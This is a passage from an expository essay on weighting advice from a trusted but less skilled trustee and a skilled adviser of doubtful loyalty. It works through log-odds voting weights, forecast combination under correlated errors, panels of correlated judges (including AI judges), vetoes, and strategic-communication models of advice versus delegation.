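Reversal also works only on an instrument wired backwards, or on an adviser who doesn't know that the family has found him out. An adviser who expects them to do the opposite can tell the truth and still get the wrong decision, so an opponent who knows he has been found out is worth much less than −2.94 suggests. This is one reason to prefer the more pessimistic assumption in Dworczak and Smolin's model, where a dishonest adviser says whatever would do the most damage.

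The other limit is the number of options. If the family must choose the best of five funds, and an infallible but opposed adviser names the third, they learn only that the third isn't the best. Laplace's general formula for n options replaces the last part of r with (1 − t)(1 − q)/(n − 1), because a liar who is mistaken about the right answer gives it only if he happens to pick it from the options he thinks are wrong. With five options, this lowers r only from 0.86 to 0.856 for an adviser the family mostly trusts, but it removes most of a known opponent's usefulness.

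### Estimates with a slant

When the answer is a number, wrong values shift the report instead of reversing it. The adviser may value the trust's house too high because he earns more if the family sells. His *slant* is the part of his error that comes from his values. Suppose for the moment that the family doesn't know its direction, so that it averages zero over the possibilities they have in mind, with variance τ². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical size of an error.)

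Let W be the standard deviation of the trustee's errors and S that of the adviser's honest errors. If all the errors are independent, the average with the smallest expected squared error gives the adviser this share:

share = W² / (W² + S² + τ²)

The basic result is standard in forecasting. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, credit it to Bates and Granger (1969) and note that both shares always lie between 0 and 1 when the errors are uncorrelated. Slant adds to the adviser's variance.

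Suppose the trustee's valuations are typically £40,000 out, and the adviser's honest errors and his slant are each typically £20,000. In units of £20,000, W is 2 and S and τ are both 1, so the adviser's share of the weight is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. Without the slant, his share would be 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if he kept the slant but made no honest errors, so greater skill alone cannot raise his share above that. For the earlier valuations of £400,000 from the trustee and £500,000 from the adviser, the combined figure is about £467,000, and greater skill could raise it to at most £480,000.

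The trustee has more influence in an average than in a vote. When the two disagree in a vote, she loses whenever the adviser is more reliable, but in an average she keeps at least a fifth of the weight however skilled he becomes. Including her estimate also reduces the typical error to about £23,000, from about £28,000 for the adviser alone.

Political scientists reached the same formula while arguing about research methods. In the model of Gerber, Green and Kaplan, the trusted but imprecise source is a randomised experiment, and the precise but possibly biased one is an observational study, which compares people who were not randomly assigned to groups. Achen restates their result in *RCTs versus Observational Research*. Enlarging the observational study reduces its random error but not its bias, so its share of the weight has a ceiling. As uncertainty about the bias grows without limit,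 that share goes to zero, however many people the study covers. Gerber, Green and Kaplan called the apparent value of such studies an illusion and argued that, under these conditions, they deserve little or no funding.

Achen accepts the mathematics but objects to the one-sided assumptions, because experiments can mislead too. An experiment on voters in a Michigan Republican primary may reveal little about Democrats in a Louisiana general election. Once he gives the trusted source an uncertain bias, the other source's share rises. Similarly, the trustee may love the house and overvalue it in good faith. If her judgment has an unknown bias, typically of £20,000, the adviser's share rises from 0.67 to 0.71, and its ceiling from 0.80 to 0.83. Reliable values don't guarantee unbiased estimates, and using the simple formula as if they did gives the weak judge too much weight.

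Only the part of the adviser's bias that the family can't predict should reduce his weight. If they know that he adds £30,000 to every valuation, they can subtract it, just as they can reverse the advice of a known opponent.

The assumption that the slant averages zero is harder to defend, since an adviser who earns more from a sale has a reason to lean the same way each time. In *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on this assumption when researchers combine one experiment with many observational studies. If the studies' biases average zero, combining enough of them brings the estimate as close to the truth as researchers want. If the average bias is unknown and researchers try to estimate it from the same data, the observational studies don't change the estimate at all. The calculated margin of error still shrinks, which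 makes people more confident for no reason. Wu and colleagues suggest adding studies of treatments known to have no effect, where any effect that appears must be bias. The family could similarly ask the adviser to value a few houses whose sale prices they already know.

The slant variance and the earlier trust probability describe the same doubt in two ways. Suppose the adviser has no slant with probability 0.9, and otherwise has one of typically £63,000 in an unknown direction. The overall slant variance is then the same as before, so 0.67 is still the best fixed share. But a fixed share ignores the gap between the two valuations, and a large gap is a reason to suspect him. If the errors and any slant follow a bell curve, his best share is about 0.77 when he and the trustee are £20,000 apart, 0.66 when they are £100,000 apart and 0.28 when they are £200,000 apart. At £200,000, the chance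 that he has no slant has fallen from 90 per cent to about 2 per cent.

### Can one number stand for trust?

For a single yes/no question, only the average level of trust matters, because r changes linearly with t. Suppose the family can't settle on a trust of 0.9 and thinks 0.8 and 1 are equally likely. The adviser's effective reliability would be 0.77 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, which averages to 0.86, the same as with a trust of 0.9.

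Over a series of questions, an adviser whose values don't change will get about 95 in a hundred right if he is honest and about 5 if he is opposed, so his score won't be near the average of 86. The trustee alone would get about 70. Following the adviser is better on average, but a family that couldn't survive the bad case might reasonably refuse the gamble, at least until it had some record of his advice to judge by.

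A more serious objection is that people are rarely loyal or disloyal about everything. The adviser may be honest about tax and pensions, where he earns a flat fee, but unreliable about funds that pay him commission. Suppose the family's trust in him is 0.99 on the first kind of question and 0.6 on the second, and both kinds are equally common. The family's average trust in him is then 0.795, and his effective reliability is about 0.77. Because this is higher than the trustee's 0.7, a family that used a single trust figure for all questions would follow him on everything and be right about 77 per cent of the time.

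With a separate number for each domain, they would follow him on tax and pensions, where he is right 94 per cent of the time, and the trustee on funds, where he is right only 59 per cent. They would then be right on 82 per cent of all questions. On funds, their trust in him is lower than the trustee's skill, so no new qualification of his would change whom they follow.

Setting trust by domain fits the theory, which also treats skill as specific to a domain. Shapley and Grofman define competence as the probability of choosing correctly "on choices of this kind". The formulas for r, its ceiling and the required skill still hold if t, like p and q, refers to one kind of question.

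Whatever the value of t, the weights don't apply when the two judges want different things and neither is wrong, as when one sincerely favours growth and the other income. Shapley and Grofman exclude such cases from their models, but they add that many apparent disagreements about goals are really about what an action will lead to. If both judges want the children to be able to afford university but disagree about which fund will pay for it, the weights still apply.

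Dividing trust by domain also has drawbacks. Each narrower domain leaves fewer past decisions from which to judge the adviser, and somebody has to decide which domain a new question belongs to. If the adviser decides, he can present buying a fund as pension planning, and the family will give his advice a weight of 2.77 when it should be 0.36.

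## Correlated errors between the judges

The calculations so far have treated the trustee's and the adviser's mistakes as unrelated. But if she relied on his brochure, the same misleading claim could fool them both. For a yes/no question, shared mistakes usually don't change whom the family should follow, but they do change how sure the family can be. When the family averages two valuations, shared mistakes can reduce the trustee's weight to zero or below.

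### Agreement and disagreement

The trustee is right with probability p = 0.7. After the family allows for doubt about the adviser's values, his report is right with probability r = 0.86. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.14 = 4.2 per cent of questions.

The correlation between the judges' errors is the difference between the actual chance that both are wrong and the chance under independence, divided by √(p(1 − p)r(1 − r)), which here is 0.159. A correlation of 0.4 therefore adds 0.4 × 0.159, or 6.4 percentage points, to the chance that both are wrong. Because each judge's own error rate stays the same, the chance that both are right also rises by 6.4 points, and the chance of each of the two kinds of split falls by 6.4 points. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for independent errors and the figure in brackets is for a correlation of 0.4.

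| | Adviser's report right | Adviser's report wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustee right** | 60.2% (66.6%) | 9.8% (3.4%) | 70% |
| **Trustee wrong** | 25.8% (19.4%) | 4.2% (10.6%) | 30% |
| **Total** | 86% | 14% | 100% |

The totals are enough to prove that correlation doesn't change whom to follow. Each judge's reliability is the sum of two cells:

r = P(both right) + P(only the adviser right)

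p = P(both right) + P(only the trustee right)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

P(only the adviser right) − P(only the trustee right) = r − p

The difference is 16 percentage points at any correlation. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, and the four cells have the same probabilities for both kinds. Then, if r is greater than p, the adviser is more likely to be right when the two judges disagree. When they agree, the chance that both are right exceeds the chance that both are wrong by p + r − 1, or 56 points. The family should accept the answer when the judges agree and follow the adviser when they disagree. It will then be right 86 per cent of the time, whatever the correlation.

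Its confidence in particular answers should change a good deal, however.

| Correlation | Share of questions that split | Agreed answer right | Adviser right on a split | Adviser's weight | Trustee's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 93.5% | 72.5% | 1.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 29.2% | 89.6% | 77.4% | 1.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 22.9% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 1.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 16.5% | 83.5% | 98.4% | 2.88 | −1.26 |

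The last two columns give log-odds weights that allow for the correlation. Their sum is the log-odds that an agreed answer is right, and their difference is the log-odds that the adviser is right when the two disagree. At a correlation of 0.4, the trustee is still right 70 per cent of the time, but her opinion has almost no value as evidence because the adviser's report is about 86 per cent likely to be right whether or not she agrees with it.

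Above a correlation of about 0.42, the weak judge's weight is negative, so her agreement is a reason to trust the competent judge slightly less. At 0.6, she is nearly always wrong when he is, so when they disagree, she is probably the one who is wrong. With these error rates the correlation can't exceed 0.62, because at that point she shares all his mistakes. An answer they agree on is still far more likely to be right than its opposite.

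### When correlation does change a yes/no decision

Correlation starts to matter when a proposal needs more than a narrow balance of evidence in its favour. If only one proposal in five is good, a yes from the adviser alone isn't enough under independence, as the family calculated earlier. With a correlation of 0.4, the same yes makes the proposal 59 per cent likely to be good, so the family should approve it. Correlation also makes a joint yes weaker evidence. If one proposal in ten is good, a joint yes makes a proposal 61 per cent likely to be good under independence but only 41 per cent likely at 0.4. Requiring both judges to approve, which gives the trustee a veto, therefore protects the family less when their errors are correlated.

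The proof also fails if the judges share mistakes on one kind of proposal but not on the other. Suppose the adviser's effective reliability is 0.8. On good proposals, the trustee misses every opportunity the adviser misses, plus another 10 per cent of them. On bad ones, she is always right when he is wrong, perhaps because the salesmen design their pitches to impress professionals. He therefore says yes and she says no on 10 per cent of the good proposals and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a proposal that he accepts and she rejects is twice as likely to be bad as good, and the family should follow the trustee even though the adviser is the better judge overall.

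This cannot happen if each judge is equally reliable on good and bad proposals and the adviser's reliability r exceeds (1 + p)/2, where p is the trustee's reliability. At least r − p of the good proposals produce this split and at most 1 − r of the bad ones do, so above that threshold the split is more common among good proposals. For this trustee the threshold is 0.85, which the family's adviser barely exceeds at 0.86.

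### When the weaker estimate deserves a negative weight

Numerical estimates are more sensitive to correlation, because any change in the weights moves the answer. Let W and S again be the standard deviations of the trustee's and the adviser's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Leave slant aside for now. If the trustee's share of the average is w, the variance of the combined error is

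w²W² + (1 − w)²S² + 2w(1 − w)ρWS

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the share with the smallest expected squared error:

w = (S² − ρWS) / (W² + S² − 2ρWS)

This is the general form of the Bates and Granger formula from 1969. The denominator is positive except when the two judges' errors are identical, so the trustee's share is negative whenever ρWS exceeds S², which means whenever

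ρ > S / W

The weaker estimate should get a negative weight if the correlation between the judges' errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. If a trustee is typically £40,000 out and an adviser £20,000 out, that ratio is 0.5. The table shows the result when the trustee values the house at £400,000 and the adviser values it at £500,000.

| Correlation | Trustee's share | Combined valuation | Typical error |
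|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | £480,000 | £17,900 |
| 0.3 | 11% | £489,000 | £19,600 |
| 0.5 | 0% | £500,000 | £20,000 |
| 0.7 | −18% | £518,000 | £19,300 |
| 0.9 | −57% | £557,000 | £14,700 |

With a negative share, the combined figure lies outside the range of the two estimates. Radchenko and colleagues' explanation is that highly correlated forecasts tend to miss on the same side. Suppose the trustee's error is always twice the adviser's and in the same direction. If she says £400,000 and he says £500,000, the house must be worth £600,000, because only then is he £100,000 too low and she £200,000 too low. Comparing her estimate with his therefore reveals the direction and size of his error.

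The trustee's weight can be negative only if she reacts more strongly than the adviser to something that misleads them both, such as newspaper stories about a falling market. Sharing a source isn't enough. If both valuations include the same surveyor's error and their other errors are independent, the covariance ρWS equals the variance of that shared error. This can't exceed S², so her weight can't fall below zero.

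Zero is a natural place to stop lowering a judge's weight. Radchenko and colleagues describe the case where one forecast is the other plus noise. If the trustee starts from the adviser's figure and adds mistakes of her own, her best weight is zero, because his figure already contains everything useful in hers.

### Why people seldom use these weights as they stand

The formula works well when W, S and ρ are known. When people have to estimate them, it can give extreme weights, especially if the two forecasters are about equally accurate and their errors are highly correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.98, and the trustee is typically wrong by £21,000 and the adviser by £20,000. The trustee's share is then −65 per cent, and the combined valuation is £565,000. If the family has mixed up which of them is slightly better, her share becomes 165 per cent and the valuation £335,000. Radchenko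 and colleagues show that at exactly equal accuracy and perfect correlation, the best weight has no stable value. When the weights come from a regression on past forecasts, the variance of an estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 25 at 0.98.

Clemen and Winkler (1986) ran into this problem with real data in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, which tested several ways of combining four leading models' forecasts of growth in US gross national product. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. In one extreme case, weights estimated from only five earlier quarters ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The combined forecast was −9.0 per cent, although the individual forecasts lay between 3.3 and 8.5 per cent and actual growth was 6.8 per cent.

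A simple average had a mean squared error 17.6 per cent lower than the theoretically best method, even when that method's weights were estimated from twenty quarters. Assuming that the errors were independent did almost as well, with a reduction of 17.4 per cent, although the assumption was plainly false. According to the econometrician Graham Elliott, Bates and Granger had noticed in their original paper how well simple averages do.

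The simple average is a poor model for the family, though. Clemen and Winkler studied four forecasters who were all in the same "league", and they suggest that the average may be less appealing when some forecasters are consistently better than others. If the trustee's errors are twice the adviser's, an equal split gives a typical error of £22,400 with independent errors and £26,500 with a correlation of 0.5. Relying on the adviser alone gives a smaller error in both cases.

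Assuming independence is safer. It gives the trustee a fifth of the weight, and if the correlation is really 0.5, the typical error is £21,200 instead of the best possible £20,000. If the family suspects a higher correlation, it can set her share to zero, as forecasters commonly do when a weight comes out negative. Radchenko and colleagues find that this rule is often too strict, and that it is better to allow somewhat negative weights, with a limit chosen from past data. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method beat equal weights by more than 10 per cent for inflation and more than 20 per cent for unemployment. But the method requires a long record of forecasts, and the family has sold very few houses.

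### Slant gives the weak judge some weight back

Doubt about the adviser's values pushes in the other direction. If his slant has variance τ² and is unrelated to the trustee's errors, the trustee's share becomes

w = (S² + τ² − ρWS) / (W² + S² + τ² − 2ρWS)

The slant adds to his variance but not to the covariance. If the slant is typically £20,000, as before, the trustee's share is 33 per cent when the correlation between her errors and his honest ones is 0, 25 per cent when it is 0.5 and 8 per cent when it is 0.9. Her share reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect, so a slant of this size is just large enough that she should never get a negative weight.

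This protection disappears if she shares the adviser's slant. Suppose she reads his sales material and absorbs all of his slant, on top of her own errors. If their honest errors are independent, the best share to give her valuation falls back to 20 per cent, the same as if he had no slant. But no average of the two valuations can remove a slant that both contain, so the typical error rises from £23,000 to about £27,000.

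A bias the family can partly predict has a different effect. Radchenko and colleagues consider forecasters whose past errors help predict their next ones. If both forecasters are likely to err in the same direction, and the weaker one by more, the weaker one can deserve a negative weight even when the unpredictable parts of their errors are uncorrelated.

### How many judges does a panel really contain?

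With a panel of weak judges, correlation limits how much the family gains by adding more of them. Suppose n aunts each value the house, with the same typical error and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their average is the variance of one aunt's error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent aunts that multiplier would be 1/n, so the panel is as good as this number of independent aunts:

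effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula for the effective number of independent judges to a 1965 work by Kish and applies it to panels of AI models. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred to only 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar bounds for more general cases. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the contribution of an extra correlated expert as "usually very little".

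The formula applies only to equally skilled judges, so it doesn't suit the trustee and the adviser. At a correlation of 0.5, it would treat them as equivalent to 1.33 independent judges, but if the adviser has no slant, even the best combination of their valuations is no more accurate than the adviser's alone.

The effective number can also mislead when people vote instead of averaging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, because the pattern of shared errors matters as well as their average correlation. Suppose three aunts are each right 70 per cent of the time and each pair has an error correlation of 0.2, which makes their effective number 2.1. The majority is right on 86.8 per cent of questions if their shared mistakes always involve all three aunts, but on only 60.4 per cent if they always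 involve exactly two. If the aunts were independent, the majority would be right on 78.4 per cent. The first pattern does better because most of the mistakes are made by one aunt alone, and the other two outvote her.

### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Shapley and Grofman give an example in which a unanimous vote proves the group wrong. One of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. The other two are independently right with some fairly high probability, say 0.9. Each voter is equally likely to be the bad one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time.

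The three can never all be correct, so when they agree, they are all wrong. This happens on 1 per cent of questions. On the rest they divide two to one, and the majority is right about 82 per cent of the time. A family with three such advisers should therefore follow the majority when they divide and do the opposite when they agree. It would be right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for majority voting. No set of weights can reproduce this rule, because adding one more vote for an answer can make it less likely to be right.

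The voters' errors are negatively correlated in this example. If one voter is right, the chance that a particular other voter is right falls from 60 per cent to 45 per cent, because the bad voter is now more likely to be among the other two. Ordinary shared mistakes raise that chance instead. The example is still relevant to advisers with uncertain values, since a family may well know that one of its three advisers works for the other side without knowing which. Two judges can't get into this position under the symmetric assumptions, because an answer they agree on is always more likely right than wrong if p and r add up to more than 1.

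For larger groups, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs whose members influence one another but not outsiders. The group finds the best rule within each bloc, works out how often that rule is right, and gives the bloc a log-odds weight as if it were one person. They apply this to nine voters in three districts, where each district has one voter who is certain to be wrong. At an average skill of 0.6, a simple majority of all nine is right 88.6 per cent of the time, while a majority of the district majorities is right 90.5 per cent of the time. In the trustee's family, four aunts who always repeat the same newspaper's view form one bloc with a weight of 0.85. Counted separately, they would have a combined weight of 3.39, enough to outvote the adviser, whose weight is 1.82.

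### One set of values, many decisions

Errors can also be correlated across decisions, and this may be the most important correlation for an adviser of uncertain loyalty. He is either honest or dishonest throughout, so his score over a hundred decisions will be near 95 (with probability 0.9) or near 5, not near the average of 86.

In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann trace dependence of this kind to common causes. Fine weather, for instance, may put every juror in a forgiving mood, so that one vote to acquit makes another more likely even if the defendant is guilty. If people don't influence one another, their opinions become independent only once all the common causes are held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss several people judging one question, but their reasoning also applies to one adviser answering many questions, because his values are a common cause of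 all his reports. If the family knew his values, it could treat his remaining mistakes as unrelated.

The correlation between his errors on any two decisions is

t(1 − t)(2q − 1)² / (r(1 − r))

With a trust t of 0.9 and a skill q of 0.95, the correlation between his errors is about 0.61. By the formula for the effective number, a hundred of his decisions therefore spread the family's risk about as well as 1.6 unrelated ones. If his values were drawn afresh for each question, his score over a hundred questions would typically be within three or four of 86, and he would do worse than the trustee only a few times in a thousand. Because his values are drawn only once, he does worse about one time in ten, and in those cases he gets around 65 fewer questions right.

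Hiring an adviser's colleagues doesn't help much if their values all come from the same firm. Suppose a second adviser is as skilled as the first and is honest exactly when the first is. When the two agree, they are right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for two advisers whose values are unrelated. However many colleagues from the firm agree, their answer is at most 90 per cent likely to be right, because that is the chance that the firm is honest.

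A family that expects many decisions should also consider the splits together. An honest adviser with these figures disagrees with the trustee on 32 per cent of questions, and an opposed one on 68 per cent. If the adviser's and trustee's errors are independent and the first three questions all produce splits, the chance that the adviser is honest falls from 90 per cent to 48. Each of his three answers then has only a 44 per cent chance of being right, so the family should side with the trustee on all three, although it would have followed the adviser on any one alone.

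### How mistakes come to be shared

The most common cause of correlated errors is probably a shared source. The paper *Combining Overlapping Information* describes experts whose opinions are dependent because they have some of the same facts. Using different documents doesn't necessarily solve this. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model the correlation between two judges as the result of five factors, including how many cues they use, how they weight them and how consistently they apply them. The most important factor is how closely the cues are correlated with one another. If the trustee reads a newspaper and the adviser reads a broker's report, but both rest on the same company accounts, false accounts will mislead them both.

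Teaching is another cause of correlated errors. If the trustee learned about investment from the adviser, she may have picked up his blind spots along with his knowledge, so her agreement is weak evidence that he is right. People who train AI systems face a similar problem. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between AI judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones, though Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in only one of two data sets. Judges can also have a common origin without having a common developer. In *RoPoLL* (2026), AI judges' scores were more alike on a benchmark where another AI model had supplied the reference answers than on benchmarks that people had marked.

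The third cause is persuasion, which is the easiest to mistake for an improvement. Suppose that after talking to the adviser, the trustee adopts his answer on a random half of all questions and keeps her own on the rest. She is now right 78 per cent of the time, up from 70, because she is copying someone better. But her answers give the family less information. When she and the adviser agree, they are right 88.9 per cent of the time, down from 93.5, and when they disagree, he is right 72.5 per cent of the time, the same as before.

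Influence between the judges doesn't always correlate their errors. Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that having an opinion leader doesn't easily rule independence in or out. A trustee who learns from the adviser how to read a balance sheet, and then studies papers the adviser has never seen, might gain skill while still making mistakes that are mostly independent of the adviser's.

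Persuasion is more dangerous when the adviser is dishonest. Honest mistakes that he and the trusted judge share can't produce a high correlation between her answers and his reports, because an opposed adviser who misreads a proposal as she does will reverse his answer and be right while she is wrong. With a trust of 0.9 and a skill of 0.95, shared misreadings alone can raise the correlation to at most 0.18. For the correlation to reach 0.4, she would have to be wrong on at least 64 per cent of the questions where an opposed adviser gives a false answer, compared with 30 per cent of questions overall, so he would have to be deceiving her most of the time. The family can make deception harder by having her work from papers he didn't choose and write down her answer before she hears his.

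## Vetoes, separate domains and referral of single cases

When two judges disagree on a yes/no question, the one with more weight always wins, so people who want the other to count usually divide authority differently. They may require both judges to approve, ask each judge a different part of the question, or let one judge decide most cases and refer the rest to the other.

### When both judges should have to approve

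Suppose a good investment gains the family 1 and a bad one loses L, while refusing leaves them where they were. If a proposal has probability x of being good, accepting it is worth x − (1 − x)L on average. This is positive when

x / (1 − x) > L

so the odds that the proposal is good must exceed L. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, derive the general version.

The trustee is right with probability p = 0.7, and the adviser's effective reliability r is 0.86. We assume that their errors are independent and that good and bad proposals are equally common. If the adviser approves a proposal and the trustee rejects it, the odds that it is good are (0.86 × 0.3)/(0.14 × 0.7), or 2.6. If both approve it, the odds are (0.86 × 0.7)/(0.14 × 0.3), or 14.3. The trustee's veto therefore makes sense only when the odds required to accept a proposal lie between 2.6 and 14.3.

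| Loss from a bad investment (L) | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 2.6 | Accept if the adviser says yes |
| 2.6 to 14.3 | Accept only if both say yes |
| Above 14.3 | Refuse, whatever they say |

(If L is below about 0.4, the trustee's yes is enough too, because missing a good investment is then much the worse mistake.)

The unequal costs are the only reason to give her a veto, since she is no better a judge when L is 5 than when it is 1. At L = 5, counting the gain from each good investment as 1, the family gains 8 per hundred proposals by following the adviser alone and 19.6 by requiring both to approve. However, requiring both means the family turns down 40 per cent of the good proposals instead of 14 per cent. Her veto also can't stop an opposed adviser from rejecting a good investment.

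As long as errors are independent, the upper limit of the middle band is (p/(1 − p))² times the lower one, or 5.4 times for this trustee. The adviser's reliability moves the band without changing that ratio. If the family knew the adviser was honest, the band would run from 8.1 to 44.3. A better trustee widens the band. If the trustee's skill were 0.8 and the adviser's reliability were 0.86 again, it would run from 1.5 to 24.6. If only one proposal in five is good, both limits fall to a quarter of their values.

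Correlated errors nearly eliminate the band. At a correlation of 0.4, it runs only from L = 5.7 to L = 6.3. Within it, at L = 6, the trustee's veto adds just 0.6 per hundred proposals, compared with 16.5 if the errors were independent.

### Facts for one judge, values for the other

Another idea is to ask each judge only for what they are good at. The adviser would say how investments are likely to perform, and the trustee would decide how much risk the family should take and whether it needs income now or growth later. The adviser's doubtful values would still matter, because he knows that the trustee will act on his facts, and he can use them to steer her.

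The standard analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert observes a fact, represented as a number, and sends the decision-maker a message about it. She then chooses an action that affects them both. Sending a message has no direct effect on either one's payoff. The decision-maker can't check the message or commit in advance to a response, but she knows exactly how the expert's aims differ from hers.

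*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies their simplest example to financial advisers. Suppose the trust has £1 million, and the right amount to put into shares is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the whole fund. The adviser knows the right amount, but because of his commission he wants the family to invest £50,000 more. The trustee and the adviser each want to minimise the squared distance between the amount invested and the amount they prefer.

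If the trustee believed every figure, he would add £50,000 to each, so she can't go on believing them. He can still be believed if he is vague. In the most informative equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change, he reports only one of three ranges:

| Right amount | Amount the trustee invests |
|---|---|
| Below £133,000 | £67,000 |
| £133,000 to £467,000 | £300,000 |
| Above £467,000 | £733,000 |

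The boundaries fall where he has nothing to gain from lying. When the right amount is £133,000, he wants £183,000, which is equally far from £67,000 and £300,000. For this to hold at every boundary, each range must be £200,000 longer than the one below it, which is four times his bias. His reports are therefore vaguest at the top, the direction he wants to push her.

If b is his bias as a fraction of the fund, he can report N different ranges only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The mean squared error is then

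1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

If the adviser's bias is £50,000, her typical error (root mean square) is £126,000, even though he knows the exact answer. If she invested half the fund without advice, her typical error would be £289,000. Once his bias reaches a quarter of the fund, only one range remains, and she learns nothing from his advice.

There is always also an equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and the decision-maker ignores him. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain conditions, both would choose the most informative equilibrium if they had to choose before the adviser learned the facts. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but they repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

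Separating facts from values works better where the model's assumptions fail. If the adviser has to show her contracts or sale prices, he can't shade them so freely. It also helps if the truth can take only a few values. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, his notes for a course at MIT, points out that an expert with a small bias can then be completely honest, because he can't exaggerate by a small amount. If the right amount had to be a multiple of £250,000, an adviser who wanted £50,000 too much would have no reason to lie, since the next step up would overshoot what he wants by £200,000.

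The family can also choose questions on which the adviser's bias cancels out. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and his advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. The trustee could likewise ask the adviser which of two funds is better if both pay him the same commission, but she couldn't safely ask him whether to buy either.

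Crawford and Sobel assume a reader who discounts every message correctly. Ottaviani adds clients who take recommendations literally. If half of an adviser's clients do so and he can't tell which, he inflates each figure by £100,000, twice his bias. The sophisticated clients subtract this and learn the exact truth, while the literal ones invest £100,000 too much. Recommendations in this calculation can exceed the size of the fund, and Ottaviani suspects some of his conclusions would change if they couldn't.

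An adviser can manipulate an average in a similar way. If the trustee gives the adviser's house valuation two thirds of the weight, the adviser can raise the final figure by £20,000 by adding £30,000 to his own. The slant formula assumes his slant is fixed, so it doesn't account for an adviser who changes his slant to suit his weight.

### When handing over the decision is better

Because so much information is lost in the conversation, the trustee may do better to let the adviser choose the amount himself. He will invest £50,000 too much every time, but her typical error when she decides on his advice is larger, at £126,000.

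Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, makes this comparison in a more general model. A decision-maker can ask a better-informed agent for advice or hand him the decision. She does better to hand it over unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. The agent's decision favours his own interests but uses everything he knows. If she asks for advice and decides herself, she avoids that bias but learns only what he is willing to reveal.

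The table gives typical errors for the £1 million fund. In the last column, the adviser decides but may not put more than a set amount into shares. Ottaviani credits Holmström with showing that the best limit is the whole fund minus the adviser's bias, which is £950,000 for a bias of £50,000.

| Adviser's bias | Ranges he can report | Trustee decides after advice | Adviser decides | Adviser decides up to a limit |
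|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | £57,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | £126,000 | £50,000 | £48,000 |
| £100,000 | 2 | £176,000 | £100,000 | £93,000 |
| £200,000 | 2 | £247,000 | £200,000 | £171,000 |
| £270,000 | 1 | £289,000 | £270,000 | £216,000 |
| £350,000 | 1 | £289,000 | £350,000 | £256,000 |

Delegating the decision is better than asking for advice whenever the adviser's reports would contain any information. Delegation is still better at a bias of £270,000, where the reports would contain none, and the trustee would do better to guess only if the bias exceeded £289,000. For a small bias b, the mean squared error is about b/3 with advice and b² with delegation, so halving the bias halves the error with advice and quarters it with delegation. (Ottaviani's draft gives a larger figure for advice because its formula omits a square, but the ranking is the same.) Ottaviani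 also shows that delegation remains better if the adviser sometimes has only a meaningless signal, as long as his advice would be informative.

Limiting the adviser's choices works better than giving the whole decision to either the trustee or the adviser. The limit rules out the choices where the adviser's bias would do the most harm and leaves him free to make the others. But to set the limit, the trustee has to know the size and direction of that bias, and the family knows neither.

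Keeping control can be the better choice when the trustee doesn't know the direction of the adviser's bias. Suppose he is equally likely to want £50,000 too much or £50,000 too little. When he names £400,000, the right amount is equally likely to be £350,000 or £450,000, so the trustee's best response is to invest £400,000. He then gets what he wants and has no reason to exaggerate. She departs from his figure only at the extremes, never investing less than £50,000 or more than £950,000. Ottaviani shows that this gives the same result as letting him decide within the best limits, with a typical error of £48,000, and so does better than letting him decide without limits. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, also find that a decision-maker may do better to keep control and ask for advice when she is uncertain about the expert's bias.

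Dessein's result also depends on the decision being a matter of degree. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies a choice between accepting and rejecting a project. The decision-maker has no information of her own, and the agent gets an extra benefit when she accepts a good project. He therefore recommends some projects that she would reject if she saw his evidence. If his bias is small, his recommendations are still good enough on average for her to follow, so advice and delegation lead to the same decisions. If his bias is so large that she would ignore him, delegation is worse. So for a yes/no question, the trustee loses nothing by keeping the final decision if she has no evidence of her own.

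Szalay and a co-author (2024) analyse a decision-maker who bears the cost of adapting to events, so she and her expert disagree more about larger changes. She can either hear the expert's advice and decide herself, or delegate the decision. Greater variance makes both arrangements less valuable without changing which is better. A greater risk of extreme events makes advice less valuable relative to delegation, so the prospect of extreme situations isn't in itself a reason to keep control.

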